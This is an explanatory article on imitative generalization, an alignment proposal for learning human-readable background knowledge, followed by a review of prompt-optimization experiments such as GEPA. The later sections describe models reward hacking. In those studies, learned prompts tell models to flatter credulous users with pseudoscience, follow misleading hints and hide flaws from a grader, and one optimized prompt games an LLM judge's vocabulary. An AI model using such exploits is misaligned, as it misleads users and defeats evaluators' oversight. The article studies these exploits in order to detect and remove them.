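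Christiano replied that *f* learns to predict what a person would answer, not which answer is correct. A person with blank instructions doesn't know which dog is a husky, so if *f* confidently gave the right answer, it would predict that person poorly, and training would correct it. Facts about D improve the score only if they are in Z, because there they change what people answer.

The developers may therefore let the correct answers in D influence the choice of Z, but must never use them to adjust the weights of *f*. Facts can also leak through in a less obvious way, because *f* is an imperfect copy of a person. The search might find text that makes *f* give correct answers but would mean nothing to a human reader. The fresh judgments in step 3 should catch this if people see the text before the search settles on it.

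### The network's prior, one step later

Another commenter on Christiano's post asked whether the original problem returns at the end. The final model is also a neural network, so its own prior affects how it generalizes from the people's answers.

Christiano replied that developers can draw as many random samples from D\* as they like, and that neural networks do well when training and test cases are IID. Developers can also measure the model's performance by having people label more cases. If the model's labels differ from theirs on 20 of 1,000 further cases, its overall rate of disagreement is probably between about 1% and 3%. This test wasn't possible for the jump from D to D\*, because nobody had labels for D\*. But it measures agreement with people who use Z\*, so it won't reveal a mistake in Z\* itself.

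The network's prior still has some influence. Another reader pointed out that two networks with different designs will answer some questions differently even if they learn from the same labels. Christiano had claimed that the generalization comes entirely from human beliefs, and he stood by this in the discussion, explaining that he meant generalization from one distribution to another.

He expected an image classifier trained this way to be as vulnerable as existing ones to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. He also conceded that calling neural networks "fine" with IID cases had glossed over rare failures. These need a separate remedy, as they do in iterated amplification. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that inner misalignment may also remain.

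### An oracle that explains itself

A commenter on Barnes's post proposed a simpler method, in which developers train one model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalizing explanations that seem suspicious. The commenter asked whether imitative generalization was any different.

Barnes answered that this proposal doesn't force the explanation to match the reasoning that produced the prediction. In the dog example, the model could recognize huskies by the snow and write that it looked for a wolf-like shape. Its predictions on D would be correct and its explanation would sound sensible, so it would get full marks. It would then fail on huskies standing on grass, and people couldn't have predicted this from the explanation.

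In imitative generalization, a text gets credit only for the answers that people reach by using it. If the description of a wolf-like dog were wrong or too vague, labellers who followed it would make mistakes on D, which would lower the description's score. The same people then apply the same text to D\*. The text can still be misleading, but because the answers come from using it, anyone who reads it learns something about how the system will treat new cases.

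### The limits of a few pages

The method has to compete with a network trained directly on D, and Christiano saw two main obstacles. The first is the difficulty of training. Finding a good Z may be much harder than training a network on D, and *f* has to learn how people's answers change with Z, which may be harder than learning a single set of answers. Christiano hoped that training *f* would be manageable, because it only has to be accurate for texts close to the current Z. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve such problems unless they proved impossible.

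The other obstacle is that the forecasts remain near human level. The final model imitates people who have read a few pages, and Christiano expected those people to do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D. To be competitive, the method should also do at least as well as an ordinary network on new cases from the same distribution as D, where the ordinary network faces no distribution shift.

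A model that imitates people can still do better than any of them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes five ways this can happen, including averaging out noise. If 25 people make independent errors of around 10 percentage points, their average will be off by around 2 points, and a model that predicts the average will beat nearly all of them. Like voting among copies of X, averaging doesn't correct shared errors, and everyone who relies on Z\* will repeat its mistakes.

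Barnes called imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" and told Filan that neither she nor Christiano had a version that seemed likely to work. To go well beyond human level, Christiano would replace the few pages with something like a library, which people would consult using amplification or debate.

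## Representing and judging background knowledge too large to read

Writing one word for each weight in a network with a billion weights would fill about two million pages, at 500 words a page. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them. This is only a rough estimate of scale, because not every weight carries useful information.

How much Z has to contain depends on the subject. Someone who knows the laws of motion and gravity can predict the movements of the planets from a page of notes, however many observations D contains. Nobody has found a page of notes that is enough for recognizing objects in photographs. In a comment on *Learning the prior*, Christiano pointed out that a trained network's weights are already a compressed version of D, and that Z only has to compete with them. He expected Z to be about as large as the weights.

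Developers must be able to search for a good Z of that size, a person must be able to use it for a single prediction, and someone must be able to judge how plausible it is as a whole.

### A long text or a library

One option is a much longer text, such as a guide to every breed of dog. A person labeling a photograph needs to read only the entries on dogs that look similar. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering questions with a few hours' access to Wikipedia. A person still gives the answers, but can draw on far more text than anyone has read.

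For harder questions, Christiano suggested a library that people consult with the help of debate or amplification. Two models would debate what to predict about *x* if everything in Z were true, quoting short passages as evidence, and a person would judge the debate from those passages alone. With amplification, H would instead ask copies of X to look things up in different parts of the library.

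Debaters could also argue about whether the library is plausible. Barnes told Filan that one debater might point to a passage that makes the whole library less believable and explain what is wrong with it.

The search would again rely on a model that imitates people's proposals, in this case for changes that make the library more plausible or help it fit D better. If the library has a million entries and each takes 100 attempts to get right, the search would have to try 100 million changes and score each one on all the cases it affects.

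### A second model that unfolds the library

Christiano thought a text, Z, might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the network it competes with, so writing it out would be impractical. He proposed representing Z with a second model, M_z. In the simplest version, M_z takes a number *i* and returns the *i*th word of Z, so it could represent trillions of words without anyone storing them.

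He doubted a flat sequence of words would work, because it could make M_z's task too hard. He was more optimistic about a tree, in which M_z relates a complex object to slightly simpler ones, and those to simpler ones still, until it reaches something a person can read. For instance, it might go from everything known about dogs to northern breeds, then huskies, then a sentence about a husky's ears. If every object had ten parts, twelve levels would lead to a trillion readable passages. A person with one question might need to follow only one path of twelve steps.

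Developers would search for a good tree by adjusting M_z. To judge the tree's plausibility, a person would look at one object and its immediate parts, while helpers judged the parts in the same way. But *f*, the model that predicts people's answers, needs Z as an input. If Z exists only as M_z, *f* would have to process an entire network before making each prediction.

### A compact code

To address this, Christiano proposed using a short list of numbers, *z*, to select one library out of many. People with amplified help would propose a wide range of libraries, and M_z would learn to produce similar ones, with a different *z* for each. The models that predict people's answers and plausibility judgments would take *z* as input instead of the library. Developers would then search for the *z* with the best total score.

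Because *z* consists of numbers, developers can calculate how to adjust it, which they cannot do with words. To find out what a particular *z* means, a person asks M_z to expand the relevant part of its library. Amplified people examine the libraries for a sample of *z* values and judge their plausibility, and a model learns to predict these judgments for other values.

For this to work, learning to imitate the proposals has to be easy compared with the rest of the training, and searching among codes has to be easier than searching among ordinary networks. Christiano found both hopes quite plausible. He also noted that training M_z by iterated amplification was itself an unsolved problem.

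The size of the code *z* may also be a difficulty. M_z learns what sort of library people would propose, not which library fits D, so *z* has to hold whatever is learned from D. A thousand 16-bit numbers hold 16,000 bits, about as much information as a few pages of English. If there is much more than that to learn from D, *z* has to grow and may not stay compact.

### A network with notes

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* proposes using a neural network as Z, with written notes on what its parts do. One note might be that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears, and another that the final output means "husky". To label a photograph, a person runs it through the network and checks which annotated parts respond.

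The notes can leave much of the network's computation unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs. A purely written Z would have to explain how to find edges by doing arithmetic on individual pixels, so it would be enormous and very hard to follow. With an annotated network, the labeller only needs to know that the detectors for pointed ears and fluffy fur have responded.

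The search is also easier to start because developers can first train a network on D in the usual way, which gives it detectors for many features of dogs. They can then adjust the weights and notes together.

Some false notes would make people's predictions worse. If a note called the pointed-ear detector a boat detector, labellers would make mistakes on D, and the score would fall. But calling the snow detector a husky detector would cause no mistakes on D, where every husky stands on snow. Only the plausibility judgment can catch that error. A person would find the network suspicious if they saw that snow could trigger the "husky" output without ears, fur or tail.

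In the dog example, this is fairly easy to check. But Barnes did not know what notes could let a person understand a complicated computation well enough to use everything it had learned or judge whether it made sense.

### Why judging is harder than using

Suppose a library about an epidemic contains these three statements in different volumes:

1. Each infected person infects two others.
2. About a week passes between one infection and the next.
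3. Cases double every month.

Each statement is plausible, and any two could be true together. But the first two imply that cases double every week, which contradicts the third. Someone who wants to know how long to quarantine a patient's contacts can read only the second statement, but someone judging the library has to consider all three together to notice the conflict.

Taken literally, Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true, so it is zero if any statement is certainly false. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If the statements are all versions of one claim, the chance is still about 99%. Adding the log probabilities of the statements is correct only when they are independent, and real background knowledge lies somewhere between full independence and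 1,000 versions of one claim.

Developers also cannot judge only the passages that people use on D. A passage might say that any dog on grass is a poodle. If D contains no pictures of grass, the passage has no effect on the fit, but it would cause wrong labels in D\*. Christiano argued that evaluating Z should include looking for such passages, because each unnecessary claim makes Z less probable. A model trained to point out implausible parts of Z would be rewarded during training for citing this one, but it would still have to find the passage, which is harder when Z is larger.

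A commenter on Barnes's post objected that nobody can calculate the prior piece by piece, because the parts of Z may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Barnes replied that amplification could help people with this, and that they would only have to say whether a change makes Z more or less plausible. She was not sure how serious an obstacle remained.

Her suggestion does remove much of the work. If a change replaces statement *s* with *s*′ and leaves the rest of Z alone, then

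log Prior(Z′) − log Prior(Z) = log *P*(*s*′ | rest) − log *P*(*s* | rest).

The probability of the rest cancels out, so nobody has to estimate it. But both terms on the right still depend on the rest. For example, changing "every month" to "every week" in the third statement makes the epidemic library more plausible only because of the other two statements, so the judge has to know about them.

Small errors can also build up over a long search. In the husky example, a gap of 10 in the log prior favoured the sensible rule. If judges overrated each change of a certain kind by 0.01, 10,000 such changes would add 100 to the apparent log prior. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out, but a search tends to find the changes that judges overrate.

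### Statements that shade into one another

Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, described a more technical obstacle in *Learning the smooth prior*, a set of notes from January 2021 that Hubinger posted in April 2022. Irving assumes that Z is a network that produces statements on request. It could attach a probability to each statement and answer questions about its terms, such as what counts as fluffy, but someone would still have to estimate a probability for all the statements together.

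Such a network can turn a list of internal numbers into a sentence, so that a small change in the numbers gives a slightly different sentence. Suppose the first sentence is "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf." One small change to the numbers turns "large" into "big", another turns "looks like" into "is related to", and after many more the sentence is "Tomatoes are usually red."

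Suppose each sentence is 90% likely to be true. Four versions of the husky sentence are true or false together, so the chance that all four are true is also about 90%. Adding the tomato sentence lowers this to about 81%, because tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies. Multiplying the five separate probabilities would give only 59%.

Grouping sentences with the same meaning and counting each group once does not solve the problem. Each sentence on the path from huskies to tomatoes is closely related to its neighbours, so there is no point where one group ends and another begins. Developers also can't assume that each sentence depends on only a few others, because taking smaller steps can produce any number of closely related sentences.

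They could instead follow the path and ask how likely each sentence is if the previous one is true. If there are 1,000 steps and the right answer is always 99.99%, the whole path has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 81%. But if the judge answers 99.9% each time, the result is 33%. Few people could reliably tell these two levels of confidence apart. The calculation also assumes that each sentence's probability depends only on the previous sentence.

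*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Bowman and colleagues had already generated sentences along such paths. Neighbouring sentences often shared a topic and vocabulary, but one path went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". If Z contains both, the probability that all its statements are true is zero, which is one reason to attach probabilities to the individual statements.

Irving hoped that some version of what he called the *n*-way assumption might help. This is the assumption that *P*(Z) can be calculated from the probabilities of all groups of *n* statements, for some manageable *n*. People seem to judge a book in a similar way, by choosing a few statements whose connections they can think through.

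Taken literally, the assumption is false. The *Notes* show this with a four-sided die, and a slight variation makes the point more strongly. Let A be the statement that the roll is 1 or 2, and B the statement that it is 1 or 3. The variation compares two choices for the third statement: C, that the roll is 2 or 3, and C′, that it is 1 or 4.

| | A, B and C | A, B and C′ |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
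| Any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three together | 0 | 1/4 |

Someone who knows all the probabilities in the first two rows cannot tell whether the three statements are compatible. A dishonest debater could therefore cite accurate figures for every pair as evidence that an impossible Z is plausible. Similar examples exist for groups of any size, so increasing *n* does not make the assumption exactly true.

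A debater can also mislead people in the opposite direction, making a sensible Z look extremely improbable by presenting many versions of one claim as if they were independent.

### Whether a debate could settle the prior

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought ordinary debate might be able to estimate *P*(Z). In his example, one debater puts it at 10⁻³⁰, from multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half of Z by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. The opponent accepts the first figure but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, which gives 10⁻²⁴ for all of Z. They then split the second half and continue until their disagreement is about a single sentence. With a million sentences, this takes about twenty rounds.

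The final disagreement might be over whether a husky is a type of dog. One debater claims that the probability is 99% and that nothing else in Z materially changes it. Irving objected that the person then judges only one or two statements, so the protocol seems to assume that judging pairs of statements is enough. Shah replied that the question is how likely a statement is given everything else in Z, and that the debaters can keep arguing about this, quoting from Z as they would from any large reference work.

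Irving was not convinced, because debate may work for some questions and fail for others. Neither of them could describe how the rest of the debate would go or show that a person could judge it. Irving took this as some evidence that a suitable protocol may not exist, or at least that finding one will take work.

He also worried about debaters who are consistent within each conversation but not across all of them. Suppose a quantity has 1,000 possible values, and a debater defends a probability of 1% for whichever value is under discussion. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the probabilities add up to 1,000% when they should add up to 100%. Irving calls this "lie via normalization". A method that estimates the prior for Z as a whole would have to detect it, for example by sampling values at random. An average probability of 1% in the sample would show that the total is about ten times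 too high.

He illustrates this with an argument from Tyler Cowen, which he does not vouch for, that stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. A model asked about the two policies in separate debates could recommend both. Hubinger suggests letting a debater cite what the opponent would have said about a different question. That would expose this contradiction, which can be stated in two sentences, but not one that is spread over thousands of statements and has no short summary.

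Shah doubted that an approximate assumption could stay safe as models improved, because a more capable debater would find the cases where it fails. He suggested increasing *n* along with the models' abilities. Irving answered that some approximations have a maximum error that no amount of intelligence can exceed. For instance, a well-designed computer calculation rounds its numbers, but no choice of inputs can push the rounding error past a known limit. If researchers understood how the *n*-way assumption fails, they might be able to add a large enough safety margin, but no one has established such a limit for Z.

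### Back to the weights

Christiano later came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network, which meant largely giving up on M_z. He first considered people with enough time to study in detail a Z as large as the network. If that worked, he expected it to be straightforward to extend the approach to people with less time.

Irving also thought Z would probably be a network's weights, which would produce statements only when someone asked for them. At first he suspected that this would turn the method into ordinary debate with cross-examination, in which debaters question separate copies of each other. After working through the problem of normalization, he thought the method would still add a check on probabilities across conversations.

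If Z is a network, imitative generalization is close to microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In microscope AI, developers train a network on the data in the usual way and then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People apply that knowledge themselves instead of using the network. Barnes sees two safety benefits: developers never deploy anything that resembles an agent, and they can inspect a concept before relying on it, so they could discard one that generalizes badly.

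OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of images showing what the neurons and layers of several vision networks respond to, is an example of what such tools produce. According to Barnes, the team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart, but she found it hard to say whether the images let a person use everything the networks have learned.

Microscope AI trains a network first and then extracts readable knowledge from it, while imitative generalization searches directly for knowledge that people can read. Microscope AI keeps training simple, but the network may learn things that nobody manages to extract. Imitative generalization counts only knowledge that people can use, but the search is much harder. Microscope AI also leaves every decision to a person, which might suit a company choosing a new drug but not a service that labels millions of photographs. Imitative generalization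 produces a model that can do the labelling.

The *Notes* raise the questions of whether a successful Z would just be an interpretation of the ordinary network, and whether researchers should work on interpretability directly. In a reply, Irving doubted that this would avoid the problem of the prior, because some of what a network knows is statistical and people would need a simplifying assumption to understand it. He saw two ways to make such an assumption safe. The simplified probabilities could be close enough to what the model sees for safety margins to cover the difference, or a solution to eliciting latent knowledge could let developers restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

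### What it would cost

Search is still easier in ordinary training, because working out how to adjust all billion weights takes only about twice as much computation as running the network. Representing the background knowledge as a compact code or an annotated network recovers some of this advantage, but representing it as text does not.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes expects that people learn to recognize a dog breed much more easily from examples than from an explanation, and that labellers who look for features they can name may do worse than those who rely on unconscious recognition. Diagrams could help with dogs, since people are good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help with protein folding. Barnes told Filan that writing out all the knowledge in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, would be horribly inefficient, and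 that people would have no idea what the text meant.

The method can require less human judging than it first appears to. A model can learn to predict how people would judge a debate, so people don't have to judge most debates. Once the debaters are trained, developers can skip the debate and ask for an answer that a debater could defend. Consulting Z still takes machine time. If it takes 100 calls to a model for each example where an ordinary network needs one, going through D once takes about 100 times as much computation. Christiano had thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much. The final model doesn't need these extra calls in use, because it answers directly.

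Doing without Z could take even more computation, because a debate would require going back through D for every pattern it relied on. With a billion examples in D and 1,000 such patterns, one debate would require reading individual examples a trillion times.

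## Experiments that learn instructions and hypotheses in plain language

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of imitative generalization. Such a test would need human judgments of how plausible various texts are, a search that uses those judgments, and new cases that differ from the training data. But researchers have tested the search for a text that fits the data, mostly through prompt optimization, which improves a language model's results by rewriting its instructions (the prompt) without changing its weights. Whatever the system learns from the data must therefore be in the prompt, where people can read it.

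### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method in which one model, the optimizer, rewrites the prompt of another, the executor. Developers supply a simple starting prompt, some training cases and a way to score the executor's answers. GEPA sets some of the cases aside for comparing prompts and then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
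2. The executor works through a small batch of cases with that prompt. GEPA records its reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as the error messages from a compiler.
3. The optimizer reads these records and writes a revised prompt to fix what went wrong.
4. The executor tries the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on all the cases set aside.

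When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on those cases.

In the first step, GEPA finds the prompts that beat all the others on at least some cases and picks one of them at random, favouring those that lead on many cases. It does this because a search that always picks the prompt with the best average so far tends to get stuck. Suppose one dog-labelling prompt does well overall, while another does badly overall but is the only one that works on blurred huskies. GEPA keeps the second prompt, so a later revision can build on it. Across four tasks, choosing prompts this way gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

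The learned prompts can contain lessons about how to do a task. In one task, answering a question required two searches, and the starting prompt only asked for a second query, given the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version included an instruction to aim the second query at whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should name the region.

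A prompt can also supply facts that the executor lacks. GPT-4o's programs for a new type of AMD chip used only 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average, even with ten attempts per program. GEPA's feedback included passages from technical manuals that matched the errors. With a single learned prompt and no manual to consult, GPT-4o then averaged 26.85%. But the researchers developed the prompt on the same programs they used to test it, so this result does not show that the prompt would help with other programs.

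### Results against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights towards answers that score better than its other answers to the same question. Both methods used Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts) per task, while GEPA used 3,936 on average.

| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
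|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
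| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Most of GEPA's lead comes from the two tasks that involve finding documents. On HotpotQA, reinforcement learning gained one point from 24,000 rollouts, which suggests it had barely started to learn the task. Other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is therefore good evidence that rewriting a prompt can teach a model more from limited data, but weaker evidence about which method would do better with many more rollouts. Reinforcement learning's six-point lead on AIME-2025 is small, equal to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

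Later results are mixed. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA scored close to the unmodified model on varied reasoning problems, while a method that trained on a few carefully chosen questions made clear gains. GEPA did better than that method on IFBench. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), where one model reviews another's use of software tools, GEPA improved on a hand-written prompt by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another, with a prompt about four and a half times as long.

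Prompts learned for one model can also help another. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About three-quarters of the gain carried over, although half of that portion came from HotpotQA. This suggests that much of what GEPA learned was in the meaning of the text and did not depend on the quirks of one model. However, this test changed only the model that reads the prompt, and imitative generalization concerns changes in the cases.

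### Prompts that describe an exploit

If a learned prompt contains what the system has learned, readers should also be able to see bad lessons in it. Biddulph and Carroll tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026) by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards.

In the first task, a model answered multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The model was rewarded for following the hint when there was one and for answering correctly otherwise. In the second task, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Notes from earlier conversations showed which users followed AI advice uncritically and which checked it, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with the uncritical users.

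In the third task, a word game, a model had to build chains such as "rock", "roll", "dice" (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice") and then criticize its own work. The language model that graded the chains also read the criticism, and admitting a flaw could lead it to reject a link, so the reward favoured insisting that every link was good.

One prompt from the second task set out the whole scheme. The executor was to look through the notes and classify the user as a sceptic or a believer. In the prompt's example, a user suspects that their tiles are tracking them. The executor tells a sceptic that there is no scientific evidence for this and that stress can cause such feelings. It tells a believer that industrial surveillance is a documented reality, and gives advice on signal-blocking pouches.

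Biddulph and Carroll compared these prompts with the written reasoning of models that had learned by reinforcement learning and used the exploits about as often as the prompted models did. Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit. In all three tasks, the trained models mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. In the second task, they sometimes wrote that they did not believe the user's idea, but very rarely wrote that they were treating trusting users differently.

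The choice of tasks favoured inspecting prompts over monitoring the model's reasoning. A model can follow a hint or flatter a user without planning first, so its reasoning need not mention the exploit. Cheating on a programming task usually takes planning, so it is easier to spot in the reasoning. Even on such tasks, prompts have a practical advantage, because a run of GEPA leaves a single prompt to inspect, while someone who monitors reasoning has to keep reading as new cases come in and may miss behaviour that appears only in rare ones.

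The prompt is also easy to edit, whereas nobody can remove an exploit from a network's weights by reading them. In a step they call sanitization, Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that described an exploit and keep the rest. This generally lowered the flawed reward, made the model use the exploit less, and improved its performance by the intended standard. Legitimate advice in the prompts, such as how to structure a reply, survived the deletion.

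### Where the prompts fell short

In two of the three tasks, no prompt led to as much reward as reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that some strategies are hard to put into words, as Barnes expected for recognizing dog breeds. Another is that GEPA makes a few large changes to a prompt, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the model's weights.

Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimizer examples of how a model trained by reinforcement learning handled the task. This helped even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. The optimizer could therefore turn part of what the model had learned into instructions from its behaviour alone.

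A prompt may also omit an exploit that the executor already uses. In an early version of the word game, the task was to write criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the executor often wrote none even with the starting prompt, so GEPA did not have to add an instruction to hide flaws. Hiding flaws became something to learn only after the researchers changed the task to require as many objections as possible.

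Imitative generalization guards against this because its predictor has to answer as a person with only Z would. GEPA's executor also uses everything it learned in training, so the prompt only has to contain what changes its behaviour.

### Harmless-looking text

Sanitization sometimes removed the main description of an exploit but left remnants that still encouraged it. In the task with hints, some hints were fake programs that appeared to grade the answers. A prompt that called the executor a "logic engine" for working with a grading script made it more likely to copy the answer from such a program. In the task with trusting users, a list of recommended jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. The remnants caused less exploitation than the full prompts, but a reader could easily mistake them for style advice.

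Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by reversing GEPA's goal, so that it searched for additions to a mathematics prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini do worse without contradicting the task. The text it found included remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. GEPA had found the text using problems from 2022 to 2024, so the harm carried over to problems it had not used in the search.

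Judging plausibility alone would not have caught this, because a remark about honey isn't suspicious. But a person solving the problems would have ignored the trivia and written down an answer. So having people apply Z, or having a model accurately predict what they would do with it, matters as much as having them read it.

Prompts written in ordinary language can also exploit a scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one language model judged another model's explanations of its findings. One revision of the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimizer to remove correct compliance rules. Someone comparing the two versions of that prompt could notice the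 missing rules, but a change of vocabulary is much harder to recognize as a fault.

Long prompts are also harder to inspect. *PREFPO*, by Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, criticizes existing optimizers for tending to write verbose, repetitive prompts. Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to cut instructions that do not contribute to the reward, which made the scheme for sorting users much easier to see. GEPA's prompts are up to nine times shorter than those of an earlier optimizer that fills its prompts with worked examples, but they can still exceed a thousand words.

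### Fitting a rule to data

Some tasks more directly require finding a hypothesis, a plain-language rule that explains the data. In Letters List, the rule is to spell out a word one letter at a time, and the system has to find an instruction that produces the right outputs. *GFlowPO* (2026) compares GEPA with a method that trains a model to write better prompts. GEPA was competitive early but finished with 77.0% accuracy, against 95.3% for the trained prompt-writer. The rule is easy to state in a sentence, so GEPA's lower score must come from the search or from how the executor followed the instruction.

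*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) gave GEPA a much vaguer pattern to find, namely which actions people endorse when they reply to someone's account of their own behavior. GEPA searched for an instruction that would make Qwen3 8B endorse the same actions as people had. It had 1,000 training cases and another 1,000 for comparing prompts, and made about 8,000 scored comparisons. None of its revisions beat the original prompt.

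There may be no short rule that captures when people endorse an action, since different people judge by different standards. Or GEPA may have missed such a rule because each comparison showed only whether the two verdicts matched. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a search for readable knowledge can fail to find any.

Neither result shows whether a rule stated in words would still work under distribution shift. The accuracies for Letters List come from further examples of the same task, and the search for a rule about endorsement produced no new rule to test. Ellis's model of concept learning did include a human prior, but Ellis designed it to reproduce how people learn concepts, not to test whether that prior improves answers in unfamiliar conditions.

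### What these experiments test

Biddulph and Carroll's experiments match imitative generalization in some parts and differ in others.

| Imitative generalization | Biddulph and Carroll's experiments |
|---|---|
| Z, a text of background knowledge | The learned prompt |
| People apply Z, and models learn to predict their answers | A language model applies the prompt in its own way |
| The human prior counts during the search | Only the reward counts, and a model deletes bad instructions afterwards |
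| Z has to work on cases from a new distribution | The prompt has to work on the task it was developed for |
| A final model learns from people's answers | The prompted model answers directly |

Leaving out the prior changes which text GEPA selects. In the husky example, GEPA would choose the rule about white pixels if it fit the data even slightly better. GEPA does have something like a prior, because it proposes only prompts that a language model would write, but this affects which prompts it tries, not how it ranks them.

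Deleting exploitative instructions after the search is a poor substitute for penalizing them during it. Suppose a prompt with an exploit scores 90 and drops to 60 after sanitization, while an honest prompt could have scored 75. A search that penalized the exploit from the start might have found the honest prompt. GEPA would have been unlikely to develop the honest prompt once the one with the exploit scored higher.

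GEPA returns a single text, like the simplest version of imitative generalization. One reader of Biddulph and Carroll's work suggested repeating the search from different random starting points to see whether it produces similar prompts. If the prompts scored equally well but gave different instructions for unfamiliar cases, choosing one would hide the uncertainty about how to handle those cases.

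The executor does not always have to be a model, because people could apply the candidate texts themselves in simple cases. GEPA averaged 3,936 rollouts per task, which would take a person about 66 hours at one minute each, or less than two working weeks. Harder cases would take longer.

These experiments test whether a search can produce text that people can read and usefully edit. It often can, at least when the exploit is simple and the researchers know what to look for because they created it. The experiments also test how much performance is lost by requiring readable text. GEPA matched or beat a limited amount of reinforcement learning on most of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks, but it fell short on two of Biddulph and Carroll's three. In some later studies, it barely improved on the prompt it started with.

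These experiments do not test whether readable knowledge generalizes better. That would require developing a prompt and training a network from the same data, then comparing them on cases from a different distribution, such as the huskies on grass. Sanitized prompts did better by the intended standard, which shows that removing a bad rule can help, but the model was still doing the task for which GEPA had developed the prompt.

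The experiments also don't show that people can access everything a model knows. Showing the optimizer a trained model's behaviour helped put some of the model's strategy into words, but the remaining gap in reward may be partly due to strategies that no prompt described. Another reader suggested using interpretability tools to compare the internal activity of the trained and prompted models and look for what the prompt had left out.
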